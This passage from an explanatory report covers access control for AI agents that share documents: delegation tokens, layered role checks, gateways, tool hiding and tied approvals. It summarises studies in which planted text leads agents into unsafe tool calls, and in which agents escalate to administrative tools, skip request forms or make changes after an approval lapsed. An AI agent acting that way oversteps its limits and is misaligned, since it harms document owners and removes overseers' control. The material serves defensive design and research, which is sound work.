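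Removing the grant tool from administrators may not stop them from giving people access, though. An administrator who can reset Priya's password may be able to sign in as Priya and share the contract as its owner. One who controls group membership can put Jonas into a group that already has access. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's table, in the previous section, allows for such indirect routes. Unless the company closes them too, administrators who manage accounts can in effect manage content. The company could perhaps require Priya's passkey after a password reset and have each group's own manager admit new members.

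A compromise is to let administrators share content in the console but not through the agent, which would then grant access only when a document's owner asks. This would also prevent attackers from using planted text to exploit an administrator's wider rights through the agent. The invented company still lets administrators share through the agent, because they want its help when an owner is away at a deadline. As a result, each of four administrator accounts can use the agent to ask an approver to grant access to any of 399,000 documents.

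### How the requester's identity reaches the tool

The rule works only if both names reach the gateway in a form the agent can't alter, so an argument such as "requester: Marta" isn't enough. OAuth, the standard many websites use to give one service limited access to another, solves this with tokens. A token is a credential that an authorisation server issues after checking who is asking. If the server signs the token, the recipient can detect any change to it.

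OAuth Token Exchange lets the company put both names in one token:

1. Marta signs in, and the authorisation server issues a token that identifies her.
2. The agent proves its own identity separately and receives a token of its own.
3. The software around the model sends both tokens to the server and asks for a new one that is valid at the gateway.
4. The server checks that this agent may act for Marta. It then issues a signed token with Marta as the subject and the agent as the actor.
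5. The software attaches the new token to the tool call, and the gateway verifies the signature and looks up the permissions of both parties.

The model never has to handle the tokens. However, the standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only Marta. That would recreate the borrowed login, so the gateway should reject any token for this tool that doesn't name an actor.

The two names still don't limit what the agent may do for Marta. In ordinary OAuth, a token carries "scopes", short labels such as "manage documents", and a label like that would cover every file she can share. According to NIST, concern about such coarse, static scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests, which replace the label with structured details. The contents of Marta's token might then look like this in simplified form:

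```
subject:   marta
actor:     office-agent
audience:  document-gateway
details:   action:    grant read access
           document:  contract-4471
           recipient: auditor-12
           expiry:    Friday
```

If planted text later leads the agent to share a different document, the call won't match the details and the gateway can refuse it. Vivek Vuppala, writing in Biometric Update, points out that neither standard specifies what an employee may delegate. The organisation has to decide that, and the receiving system has to enforce it.

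In his example, an employee called Emily asks for permission to view a dashboard. After she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. That authority expires if the agent doesn't use it. The request system accepts a matching submission once, and a different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation. If the connection fails after the system has saved the request, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. This matters because agents often repeat a call when they get no answer.

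Longer chains are harder to manage. If Marta's agent passes part of the task to another agent, the second agent should receive no more authority than that part requires. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification that aims to carry authorisation details along such a chain so that the authority narrows at each handover.

The ten principles that NIST published on 27 October set out its wider requirements for these systems. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, writing with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE, calls them tenets. In Biometric Update's summary, they have these aims:

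- Every agent has an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What the agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent can't alter, captures its actions.

The tenets apply to consumers as well as companies, and organisations are to apply them according to the risk of what the agent does. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, and plans demonstrations and a practice guide to close the gap. Ryan Galluzzo, one of the four authors, described a more basic starting point at a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He said the first steps are to identify agents, distinguish them from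 people, and establish who delegated what. He also said that people disagreed on whether agents need evolutionary or revolutionary standards, with more favouring evolution. A company can already do much of what he described with a token that names both parties, at least for its own staff and agents.

### Writing limits into a role

A role that only grants permission to call `grant_document_access` doesn't restrict the call's arguments, where most of the danger lies. Malik and colleagues check each call at five layers, and a refusal at any layer stops the call. Their examples come from network operations, but each has a counterpart at the invented company.

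| Layer | Example from Malik and colleagues | Counterpart at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The caller belongs to a required security group | The requester is a current employee |
| Tool | The agent may use the network map but not the device proxy | The agent may use the document system but not the payroll system |
| Function | It may read device information but not update settings | It may grant access but not transfer ownership |
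| Parameter | The environment must not match a pattern for production | The document must not be in the board's folder |
| Context | Only during an incident, on at most ten devices | Only for a grant that the requester confirmed |

The team responsible for each tool writes the roles in a text file. The role for editing the network map, for instance, inherits everything in the reader's role, adds a function that updates settings, and then restricts one argument:

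```
Topology-Writer:
  inherits: Topology-Reader
  permissions:
    functions:
      - "Topology-UpdateConfig"
    parameters:
      environment:
        denyPattern: "prod-.*"
```

The last line refuses any environment whose name begins with `prod-`. It would stop a change to `prod-east` but not to an environment named `production-east`. Another role in the same paper uses an allow pattern, which accepts only data centres whose names begin with `dc1-`, `dc2-` or `dc3-`. This pattern refuses unexpected names, which is a much better way to fail for a critical-risk tool.

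Malik and colleagues acknowledge that text patterns cannot express every constraint that depends on meaning. A pattern can require the recipient's identifier to start with `auditor-`, but it can't establish that auditor 12 is working on this contract. A 30-day limit is also awkward to write as a pattern because the latest permitted date changes every day. Ordinary code can compare dates and look up the auditor's assignment, so the company should use patterns only for names and check the other constraints in code.

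Inheritance saves work but can pass on rights that nobody meant to give. Suppose an engineer lets a new Project Lead role inherit from Board Secretary because the two need similar tools, and then gives the agent the new role. The agent can now share board papers. A permission boundary prevents this by setting a maximum that no inherited role can exceed:

P(agent) = (direct rights ∪ inherited rights) ∩ boundary

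With the board's folder outside the boundary, the engineer's mistake has no effect on the agent. Someone other than the team that edits the role needs to control the boundary, since a team that can edit both can make the same mistake in both. Malik and colleagues let tool teams write their own policies under platform-wide limits that those teams can't override, and a reviewer has to approve each change. After they moved to this arrangement, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. They admit that it relies on every tool team knowing enough about security to write a correct policy.

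The system governed more than 20 agents for eight months. Malik and colleagues report that there were no unauthorised writes and that the system blocked all 47 attempts at privilege escalation that it detected. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations and took an average of 3.2 milliseconds to decide. These are the developers' own figures. The absence of unauthorised writes is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a harmful write that a badly written policy permitted would presumably count as authorised. The agents also had little opportunity to do the worst damage, because the rules barred them from writing to the core platform or to network devices. They could write to some telemetry and office systems, although another part of the paper describes agents as read-only. For riskier changes, an agent hands the work to a "playbook", a fixed sequence of steps that people have written,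 reviewed and tested in advance.

Most refusals came at the parameter layer, which Malik and colleagues take as evidence that the layers work as intended. The pattern may be partly due to the system hiding tools that are not on an agent's list, which leaves fewer calls to refuse at the tool layer. But the researchers also found that agents regularly invented abilities they didn't have and tried to use tools outside their remit, so the system evidently still needs to refuse calls to hidden tools.

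### Roles for an agent that serves many people

Some specialists doubt that roles suit agents at all. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) argues that traditional identity systems assume long-lived human accounts, but an agent may be short-lived, update itself and act for many users at once. NIST also lists broad, role-based permissions among the old problems that agents are likely to make worse.

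If the agent's own role has to settle every case, no single role suits both Marta and Jonas. A role broad enough for Marta's requests would give Jonas an administrator's access, and one narrow enough for Jonas would be useless to her. Giving people finer roles doesn't scale either. To express ownership through roles alone, the company of 2,000 people would need a separate role for each of its 400,000 documents, and twice as many roles if it distinguished reading from editing.

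But roles can set the outer limit on access, and a rule about the particular document can decide each case within it. For Priya's request, the gateway first confirms that document owners may use the tool at all, then looks up the contract's owner in the document system, so one permission and one lookup replace 400,000 roles. Malik and colleagues write that traditional role-based access control cannot address the security problems agents create. That seems too strong, given how much of their own system consists of roles. They add a second identity and checks on arguments and context, which fit on top of the older model.

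This reply works much better for document owners than for administrators. Marta's administrator role covers every document, so checking who owns a document never blocks her. Unless the company restricts her to documents whose owners are absent, the only safeguards against a bad grant are the confirmed task and the approver.

If Marta starts a group chat with an agent and Jonas types a request in it, Jonas is the requester. The gateway has to get his name from the session that sent the message, or everyone in the channel acquires Marta's rights. Even with the right name on every call, Marta could ask the agent to summarise the contract in the channel, where Jonas would read the summary. No check on `grant_document_access` would catch this, because nobody has granted him access. The agent should answer in a shared channel only from documents that everyone present may open. Malik and colleagues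 leave a similar problem partly unsolved. When one agent's output becomes another's input, rules written for each agent separately don't determine how far the second should trust what it receives.

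## Enforcing the role check outside the model

Under the intersection rule, `grant_document_access` should run only when both the agent and the requester may make that exact call. The company still has to decide which software applies the rule. The simplest option is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "Share documents only for administrators and document owners." But the model has to interpret that sentence each time, and it may accept Jonas's claim that he is covering for Priya this week. If a server looks up the contract's owner instead, the result doesn't depend on what Jonas writes.

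### How far a rule in the prompt gets

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on agents that help run computer networks. Each of its 130 scenarios gives the agent a genuine task from an operator, along with a support ticket, log, chat message or similar text. In 80 scenarios, that text contains an attack. Half of these attacks bluntly tell the agent to ignore policy, and the other half are more plausible, such as a false claim that a manager has already approved a change. Another 40 scenarios are harmless, and in the last 10 the agent should make a high-impact change that has real approval.

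The agent chooses one of six mock tools. The most dangerous is `apply_config_change`, which alters the network. `query_topology` is read-only, but it reveals how the internal network is connected.

The paper tests each defence on 240 cases, running the 80 attacks against three small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Three of the defences only change the prompt. One warns the model that the text is untrusted, another repeats the warning after the text, and the third puts markers around the text. A fourth defence asks the same model to judge the proposed call without seeing the text. The last two are ordinary code. One, which the paper calls a static allowlist, always blocks `apply_config_change`. The other, the policy gate, allows a configuration change only if the maintenance window is open and a separate approval record, which the attacker can't edit, matches the tool, device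 and patch. If the record doesn't match, the gate runs a harmless diagnostic call instead.

| Defence | Attack cases that ended in an unsafe call | Approved changes made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.50% | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt | 25.63% | 100% |
| Warning repeated after the text | 21.67% | Not tested |
| Markers around the text | 18.33% | Not tested |
| Same model as judge | 10.00% | Not tested |
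| Static allowlist | 5.00% | 0% |
| Policy gate | 0.00% | 100% |

A warning in the prompt helps a lot, but the effect varies by model. With the warning, Llama 3.1 8B still made an unsafe call in 3.75% of cases, and Qwen2.5 7B in 63.75%. The plausible attacks also got past the warning almost three times as often as the blunt ones. Larger and newer models may do much better, but a company that relied on the prompt would have to measure the rate of unsafe calls again every time it changed the model.

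The gate blocked a call in 82.50% of the attack cases, exactly the share in which the unprotected agent made an unsafe call. It stopped these calls but did not make the model less likely to propose them.

The other code-based defence is misleadingly called an "allowlist". A real allowlist permits only the tools on it, but this one blocks a single tool and permits all the others. It stopped every unsafe configuration change. The remaining failures, 12 cases out of 240, were all calls to `query_topology`, which it never checks. In the attacks aimed at sensitive information, the agent made the unsafe read every time, whether the block was on or off. The invented company would make the same mistake if it guarded `grant_document_access` but left Jonas a search tool that can read the salary files. The block also stopped all 30 approved changes, because it could not tell a real approval from a claimed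 one.

The gate's perfect score is not very surprising, because none of the attacks came with a genuine approval record, so the gate was bound to refuse the configuration changes unless its code had a bug. Shayoni and colleagues tested for bugs separately. They took ten valid approvals, which the gate accepted, and made each invalid in nine ways, such as giving the wrong device or an expired window. The gate refused all 90. This is good evidence that the code applies the rule, but the rule protects the system only while attackers can't write to the approval record. Iyer and Babu's defence depended on the same condition. The paper explains the gate's rule for configuration changes in detail but not its rule for topology reads, and all ten approved scenarios are configuration changes, so it is unknown whether the gate would allow a legitimate topology read.

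### The gateway and the tool's own server

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies how a gateway between agents and a business application should behave. It treats an agent as a "probabilistic caller", which may pick the wrong tool, send the right tool the wrong arguments, or repeat a call needlessly. The gateway therefore denies any request that no rule explicitly allows. It also determines for itself which customer's workspace a record belongs to, since an agent could name any workspace. With one gateway, the company can keep the rule in a single place. It can also cut off access from there in an emergency, because OpenPort requires a revoked credential to stop working everywhere at once.

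The role check assumes that the agent can reach the document system only through the gateway. Suppose the company's agent also has a command line, and the document system accepts requests from any machine on the office network. The agent could then send a sharing request directly to the document system, bypassing the gateway. Vuppala's assistant did something similar when it skipped the request form and tried the permission endpoint. Zhu and colleagues explicitly assume that no such route exists, so the company must ensure this by having the document system refuse agent traffic that doesn't come through the gateway.

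The document system should also check the requester's rights itself, because the two servers hold different information. The gateway has a record of which agent is calling, what the requester confirmed and whether an approver agreed, but the contract's current owner is recorded in the document system. The document system's check also applies to every route, including any left open by mistake.

Many tools may lack this second check. In *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 6,835 tools and kept the 4,626 that return information from a store such as a database or a set of files. They had GPT-5.1 read each tool's documentation for any sign of fine-grained access control, meaning a rule that limits results by document, row, field, user, role or customer. They didn't count a key that gives access to the whole tool.

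| Source of the tools | Tools that return stored information | No fine-grained control documented |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol servers (a common standard for connecting agents to tools) | 1,938 | 1,265 (65.3%) |
| Ordinary web interfaces (REST APIs) | 1,695 | 976 (57.6%) |
| LlamaIndex (a software library that connects models to data) | 993 | 359 (36.2%) |
| All | 4,626 | 2,600 (56.2%) |

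Missing documentation doesn't prove that a control is missing. A tool with a one-line description may pass Jonas's own credential to a document system that returns only the files he may read. A control may also be documented but not work. Zang and colleagues therefore had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inspect the source of 735 plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents. In 560 of them (76.2%), it found no code that filters records by permission, but the server a plugin connects to may do the filtering. At one point the paper says that all these tools "lack tool-level permissions", but neither audit can support that claim.

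The code audit does support the claim that most of these plugins add no protection of their own. What a plugin returns depends on its credential, which is another reason to avoid a shared account such as `agent-admin`.

### Hiding tools from callers who may not use them

Before an agent can call a tool, it has to receive a description of it. The gateway can leave out the tools that a caller has no right to use. OpenPort makes this a requirement. Every tool t in the full set T requires certain scopes, the permission labels described earlier, and every connected agent a holds certain scopes. The agent sees

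visible(a) = { t ∈ T : required(t) ⊆ scopes(a), and policy allows a to see t }

The symbol ⊆ means the agent must hold every scope the tool requires. The policy condition lets an administrator switch off a tool or a field even for an agent with the right scopes. The gateway builds the list of tools from current permissions, so a tool is dropped from the list when the agent loses permission to use it.

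The formula is written for a connected agent. The company's agent works for 2,000 people, so a single list for the agent would show every employee the same tools. To follow the intersection rule, the gateway has to use only the scopes that the agent and the requester both hold:

visible(agent, requester) = { t ∈ T : required(t) ⊆ scopes(agent) ∩ scopes(requester), and policy allows both to see t }

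Suppose `grant_document_access` requires the scopes `document.read` and `document.share`. A temporary worker who owns no documents holds only `document.read`, so the agent never receives a description of the tool while working for that person. Jonas owns documents and may share them, so he holds both scopes and the tool stays on his list. He may share his own sales plan but not Priya's contract, and the list can't show this because it has a single entry for the tool, not one for each document. Hiding a tool is therefore much less effective when almost every employee may use it on something than when only administrators may use it.

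Hiding tools is also meant to keep outsiders from learning what the system can do. An attacker can find out from a tool's name, its arguments and even its error messages that a privileged function exists and how to call it. Zhu and colleagues therefore ban unauthorised tools and fields from the list, and recommend removing privileged names from error messages.

There is also evidence that agents use powerful tools when they don't need them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models on 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three ordinary ones and three with more authority or wider effects than the task needs. Two models and then human reviewers checked that any one of the six can complete the task alone. Each ordinary tool returns a temporary error on its first call and works after that, while the powerful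 tools work at once. The agent has five turns and fails if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios, with Qwen3-8B the worst at 64.9%. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Even for GPT-5.2, most failures came after an error. It used a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35, so 48 of its 53 failures followed a temporary error unrelated to permissions. Yang and colleagues call this premature escalation. In one example, a small model has to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returns a message that the service is briefly unreachable, with an instruction to retry. The model instead calls an administrative tool that forces the enrolment and bypasses the usual constraints.

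The standard is strict. In about two-thirds of its failures, GPT-5.2 had already tried two of the three ordinary tools, and many people would also lose patience by then. The simulation also makes the powerful tools unrealistically reliable. But brief outages are common, even without an attacker. Suppose the company adds the narrower tool suggested earlier, which can share only one non-confidential file with a colleague. If that tool goes down for a minute, an agent that can also see `grant_document_access` may use that instead and share the whole folder.

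Yang and colleagues reduced unnecessary escalation in three small models by telling them to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry before escalating, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail. Training the models specifically to avoid escalation worked better, though Qwen3-8B still escalated in 27.02% of scenarios. Ordinary safety training was no substitute, because a model can learn to refuse malicious requests and still use far more privilege than it needs for legitimate ones. One such method cut the harmfulness score of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9% to 6.7% on a test of malicious requests, but the model's rate of unnecessary escalation rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

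If the gateway leaves the powerful tool off the list, the agent can't escalate to it. But the agent in this test had permission to use every tool, so the gateway has to base the list on P(task), the permissions that the task needs, as well as the requester's role.

### Checking again when the call arrives

Malik and colleagues found that an agent can still try to call a tool that isn't on its list. Planted text could supply the tool's exact name and arguments. The gateway therefore has to check each call independently of the list it sent.

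Salapa (2026), in *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises*, shows how little code this takes. The paper describes a gateway for company-wide agents that looks up the caller's groups in the staff directory. Simplified, it works like this:

```
discover(caller):
    groups = directory groups of caller
    return every tool that one of these groups may use

call(caller, tool_id, request):
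    tool = discover(caller).get(tool_id)
    if there is no such tool: return 403
    if request has no risk flag: return 400
    if the flag marks it as risky: send it for review,
        and return 403 if nobody clears it
    run the tool
```

When a run starts, the agent requests its tools and the gateway runs `discover` to list them. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway runs `discover` again and checks that the tool is in the new result. If it isn't, the gateway returns 403, the web code for "forbidden". An invented tool name gets the same 403, so a caller can't find out which tools are real by guessing names.

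The gateway looks up the user's groups again when the agent calls a tool, because the agent keeps the same tool list for the whole run. Suppose the agent loads Marta's tools at 9:55 and she moves to another department at 10:00. At 10:05 the agent still has `grant_document_access` on its list. The gateway checks her groups, finds that she is no longer an administrator, and refuses to let her share Priya's contract.

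| What happens | Hiding only | Call check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text names a tool that isn't on the list | The call runs | Refused | Refused |
| Marta loses her role during a run | The call runs | Refused | Refused |
| An ordinary tool fails, and a stronger one exists that the requester may not use | The agent doesn't see it | The agent tries it and is refused | The agent doesn't see it |
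| An attacker asks the agent which administrator tools exist | It has no list of them | It can describe them all | It has no list of them |
| The directory lists Jonas as an administrator by mistake | The call runs | The call runs | The call runs |

The company needs the call check because hiding tools doesn't by itself stop forbidden calls from running. Hiding them mainly saves trouble and protects secrets. The last row shows that the two controls aren't independent, because both read the same directory. A separate check in the document system wouldn't help in Jonas's case either if it relied on that directory.

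OpenPort splits the call check into more parts. A request r goes ahead only if all of these hold:

allow(r) = valid credential ∧ permitted network ∧ within rate limit ∧ scopes ∧ policy ∧ workspace boundary

Every part of the check must pass for the call to run, so the order doesn't affect whether it runs. The order does affect which reason the gateway reports, because the gateway stops at the first failure. Zhu and colleagues recommend a fixed order so that the same failure always gives the same reason. If Jonas tries to share Priya's contract, he passes the scope check but fails the policy check, so anyone reading the log can see that he asked for the wrong document, not the wrong tool. The order is easy to muddle. In the text of Salapa's paper, the gateway rejects a call with no risk flag before it checks the caller's groups, but the printed code checks the groups first. A call that fails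 both checks is rejected either way, but the logged reason differs.

Version 0.1.0 of OpenPort has few tests of whether the implementation follows the specification. Its 20 unit tests pass, and 80 malformed requests did not crash the server. The published summary includes a test that a caller with no credential can't get the tool list, but it mentions no test of the visible-tool rule itself, under which a caller with fewer scopes gets a shorter list. The tests check three of the standard refusal codes, but not the one for a missing scope. Zhu and colleagues publish a table of what remains untested and don't claim that the software is ready for production.

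Both controls also depend on each tool doing one thing. Salapa argues for the opposite design, in which the gateway offers one general request tool for each system and the model composes whatever request it needs. It argues that hand-built functions can't keep up with the number of systems in a large company and limit the model to what a developer anticipated. But with a general tool, listing a folder and sharing it go through the same tool, so the gateway can't hide one without the other. The paper acknowledges that once the model has a credential for a system, nothing limits which calls it makes there. The credential belongs to the requester, so the document system should still refuse Jonas, but it wouldn't refuse Marta.

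Review is no safer in that design, because it relies on the model to flag risky calls. Text that can get a model to share a contract can probably also get it to treat the call as routine. The general tool seems a reasonable compromise for reading ordinary files, if its credential is read-only. Grants should stay in a separate function whose tier the model can't change.

### Rules that allow, ask or deny

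The gateway described so far either allows or denies a tool call. Most products add a third option, which is to stop and ask a person. The three options interact in ways that are easy to get wrong, as Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* shows. It documents the rules for Azure SRE Agent, which helps engineers run cloud systems.

People can set rules at three levels. An administrator sets global rules, which may allow, ask or deny. An administrator or the author of a custom agent can add rules for that agent, and any user can add rules for one conversation, but these may only allow. When the agent calls a tool, the system looks for a matching deny rule, then an allow rule, then an ask rule. If no rule matches, the product's default settings apply, and the tool runs unless those settings mark it for approval.

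Because allow rules are checked before ask rules, a user can override an administrator's approval requirement. Microsoft describes this as a convenience for someone who has already checked a tool. The agent has a Review mode and an Autonomous mode, which approves "ask" calls automatically. Administrators can write hooks (scripts or model-based judges) that run before all the rules and override them. Under this system, the company's grant tool would produce the following results.

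| Rules on `grant_document_access` | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Global ask | Waits for a person | Runs |
| Global ask, and Marta allows it in her conversation | Runs | Runs |
| Global deny, and Marta allows it in her conversation | Blocked | Blocked |
| Global deny, and a hook allows it | Runs | Runs |
| A hook asks, and Marta allows it in her conversation | Waits for a person | Waits for a person |

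The second row is the dangerous one. Marta might add the allow rule to get through a dozen harmless grants to the auditor. Rules can match arguments only for tools that run commands, so her rule would cover every document and every recipient for the rest of the conversation. If she then asked for a summary of the supplier's proposal, the planted text could trigger a grant that nobody would have a chance to stop.

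The option in the last row suits the company. A hook that always returns "ask" for this tool makes the call wait in both modes, whatever the users allow. Users can switch off a global ask, and a global deny blocks everyone. The hook should be a plain script, because a model acting as judge would bring back the problem that the gate is there to solve. An administrator could still write a hook that allows the tool everywhere. Microsoft logs every override, but only after the call has run. The company could reserve hooks for the organisation owner, so that none of the four people who may grant access can also remove the checks on granting it.

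Deny rules also have gaps, because they match names and text. One documented example blocks any Azure command that contains "delete". It covers the command-line tools but not the tool that runs Python, so a script that deletes the same resource needs a separate rule. A new tool that no pattern matches falls back to the defaults. OpenPort avoids this by denying anything not explicitly allowed, so a forgotten rule leads to a user complaint rather than a security hole the company doesn't hear about.

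### Harmful calls that a correct gate allows

A role check outside the model can only enforce the rules it has. Zang and colleagues tested such a check by dividing the records behind several tools into three membership levels and having the tools' own server filter every result by the account's level. An attacker then asked the agent 200 ordinary-looking questions and tried to rebuild the collection from its answers. The attacker recovered nothing from the nine combinations of tool and level above the account's own level, but recovered an average of 68.6% of the records in the 18 combinations the account was entitled to see. The rules permitted each answer, and no rule limited how many records an account could collect in total.

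The same can happen with a single grant. Suppose an attacker has taken over the outside auditor's account, and Priya asks the agent to share her contract with that account. She owns the contract, the agent is allowed to share it, the account exists and the expiry date is within policy. These facts are all correct, so the gateway allows the share and the attacker gets access to the contract.

Zhu and colleagues explicitly leave malicious administrators who control the gateway out of their threat model, because they can rewrite the rules before making the call. Their main protection against harmful calls that the rules allow is to hold most changes as drafts until a person has looked at them.

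## Adding an approval step that means something

Even a correct role check lets Priya share her contract with an auditor's account that an attacker has taken over. Role rules can't detect the takeover, so the company has a second person review each grant before it takes effect. How much the reviewer catches depends on who they are and what they can see.

### Who should approve

The company could ask the requester to confirm the call, or ask the document's owner or a second administrator to approve it. The table compares these options for Marta's request to share Priya's contract, except in the last row, where Priya makes the request.

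| What has gone wrong | Requester confirms | Owner approves | Second administrator approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent picked the wrong auditor | Likely to catch it | Might catch it | Only if the name looks odd |
| Planted text triggered a grant Marta never asked for | Catches it if she reads the request | Likely to question it | Only if the recipient looks odd |
| Someone has stolen Marta's session | No, unless confirming takes her passkey | Likely to question it | Catches it by phoning Marta |
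| Marta doesn't know the contract contains salary data | No | Likely to catch it | Rarely |
| Priya shares her own contract unwisely | No | No, she is the owner | Might catch it |

The company requires confirmation for every grant because it takes little effort and only Marta knows which auditor she meant. Confirmation offers little protection if Marta herself is the problem.

Priya is the best judge of who should read her contract, but Marta mostly uses the agent to share documents when their owners are away, so owner approval is often unavailable. A second administrator is nearly always available to approve instead, an arrangement Microsoft offers for device management as Multi Admin Approval. But Ines, another of the four administrators, has probably never read the contract, so she can do little more than spot a strange recipient or phone Marta.

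The company therefore sends an administrator's request to the document's owner, and to another administrator only if the owner is away. An owner's request goes to an administrator. The gateway has to look up absences in the staff system, because an attacker using Marta's account could falsely claim that Priya was on holiday. If 5% of employees are away on a given day, administrators can approve each other's requests for about 20,000 of the 400,000 documents.

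### Why the requesting credential can't approve

OpenPort, the gateway specification by Zhu and colleagues, requires that the credentials an agent uses for its calls not be enough to approve a high-risk change. Otherwise, planted text could get the agent to make two calls, one to request the grant and one to approve it. Anyone who stole the agent's token could make the same calls. The company's approval service should therefore reject the tokens that work at the gateway and require the approver to sign in separately.

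The approver's own agent can undo this separation. Suppose Ines asks her agent to clear her approval queue. The agent reads each request, including any text that an attacker has planted in it, and approves it on her behalf. To prevent this, the company has to leave the approval function out of P(agent), the set of calls an agent may make, for every user's agent.

Like Microsoft's Autonomous mode, a setting in IBM's CUGA agent removes the person from this step. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how CUGA writes code to carry out a task. Before the code runs, software outside the model scans it for sensitive tools and pauses the agent if it finds one. The agent resumes once someone approves, or without a person if an administrator has switched on automatic approval.

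### From preflight to execution

OpenPort ties the approval to one particular change. For Marta's grant to the auditor, the sequence would run like this:

1. **Preflight.** The agent sends the gateway the tool's name and arguments without asking it to run anything.
2. **Impact summary.** The gateway works out what the call would do. Here, one person outside the company could read one confidential file until Friday.
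3. **Hash.** The gateway computes a short fingerprint of the call and its impact, and returns it to the agent.
4. **Draft.** The agent submits the request with the fingerprint. If the request passes the automatic checks, the gateway stores it as a draft and changes no permissions. A request that fails them never becomes a draft.
5. **Review.** The approver accepts or rejects the draft through a separate administration service.
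6. **Execution.** Approval causes the gateway to run the stored draft and record the result.

The gateway also saves the policy that applied when it created the draft, so an investigator can later see which actions that policy allowed.

The fingerprint is

h = H(C(t, x, I(t, x)))

where t is the tool, x is its arguments and I(t, x) is the impact summary. C writes all of this in one fixed format, so that a different order of fields or an extra space doesn't matter. H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.

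Suppose the approver accepts access for auditor 12, and the agent then sends a version that names auditor 21. (The hashes are invented and shortened.)

| | What the approver accepted | What the agent sends afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `grant_document_access` | `grant_document_access` |
| Document | contract-4471 | contract-4471 |
| Recipient | auditor-12 | auditor-21 |
| Level and expiry | Read, until Friday | Read, until Friday |
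| Impact | One outsider can read one confidential file | One outsider can read one confidential file |
| Hash | 7c1e94 | b20f6d |

The impact summary is the same in both columns, so a check on impact alone would let the change through. The hashes differ, so the gateway rejects the call.

This works only if the gateway compares the new hash with the one stored alongside the approval. The hash isn't secret, and the agent could legitimately get b20f6d by running a second preflight for auditor 21. If the gateway checked only whether the agent's hash matched the agent's arguments, that check would pass. Running the stored draft is safer still, because the agent can't later swap the arguments.

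OpenPort also lets an administrator allow some tools to run without review for a limited time. The agent must then give a written justification to use a high-risk tool, but any non-empty text meets the specification. The company should keep this option off for grants.

Real products have failed to tie approvals to actions. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. One version of Cursor showed the user a command but ran it with hidden arguments. A hash that included the hidden arguments would still have matched, so the approval screen has to show everything the hash covers.

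### When the document changes during the wait

In the other five advisories, an approval remained valid after something it depended on changed. In one, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. The command was identical, so comparing it with the approval would not have revealed the change.

The same could happen to the contract. Marta submits her request at 10:00, and at 11:00 a colleague pastes salary data into the appendix. Priya, who last read the contract the day before, approves the request at noon. The tool and its arguments haven't changed since Marta submitted it, and the impact summary may not have changed either if nobody has updated the document's sensitivity label.

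OpenPort's answer is an optional check called a state witness:

w = H(C(W(t, x)))

W(t, x) is a small snapshot of the document's state, such as its version number, that contains none of its confidential text. Suppose the contract was at version 7 at 10:00 and adding the salary data made it version 8. Just before execution, the gateway takes a new snapshot and refuses the call because the hashes differ. The agent has to run preflight again, and someone has to approve version 8.

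Choosing what goes in the snapshot is difficult. If it contains the version number, any edit cancels the approval, even a corrected typo, and a document that ten people are editing may change too often to be shared. If it contains only the sensitivity label, the approval stays valid after a typo is corrected, but also after someone adds salary data that nobody has labelled. The company uses the version number for confidential files and accepts the delays. For a folder, the snapshot has to cover every file inside.

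A state witness also stops protecting the document once the grant takes effect. If the colleague pastes in the salary data on Wednesday, with the grant already in effect, the auditor can read it until Friday. Sharing a fixed copy of version 7 would prevent that. Zhu and colleagues list tests of the check as future work in version 0.1.0, so it is still more a specification than a tested product.

### When someone withdraws the approval

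If Priya approved the request and then changed her mind, the contract would still be at version 7, so the state witness would match. Santos-Grueiro therefore argues that the server must check both the approval and the facts the approval depended on at the moment it makes the change.

The gateway has to find a single approval that passes every test. Suppose Priya approves sharing version 7. Adding the salary data creates version 8, which Ines approves before she notices the data and withdraws her approval. If the gateway checks separately whether any approval is still valid and whether anyone approved the current version, Priya's approval passes the first check and Ines's passes the second, even though no valid approval covers version 8.

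One of Santos-Grueiro's experiments shows that a company can't rely on the agent to check whether an approval still holds. Five models carried out service tasks under a prompt that allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. In 36 runs per model, the approval or one of those conditions changed partway through. When nobody told the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, those numbers fell to 1 and 0, but the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B still made an unauthorised change in 15 runs, mostly because it sent the change before the notice could arrive. In many of the runs without a notice, the agent had no way to discover that the approval or condition had changed, so the results are weak evidence of carelessness. When the server rechecked, it stopped every unauthorised change, but this was guaranteed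 because the server and the scoring used the same rule.

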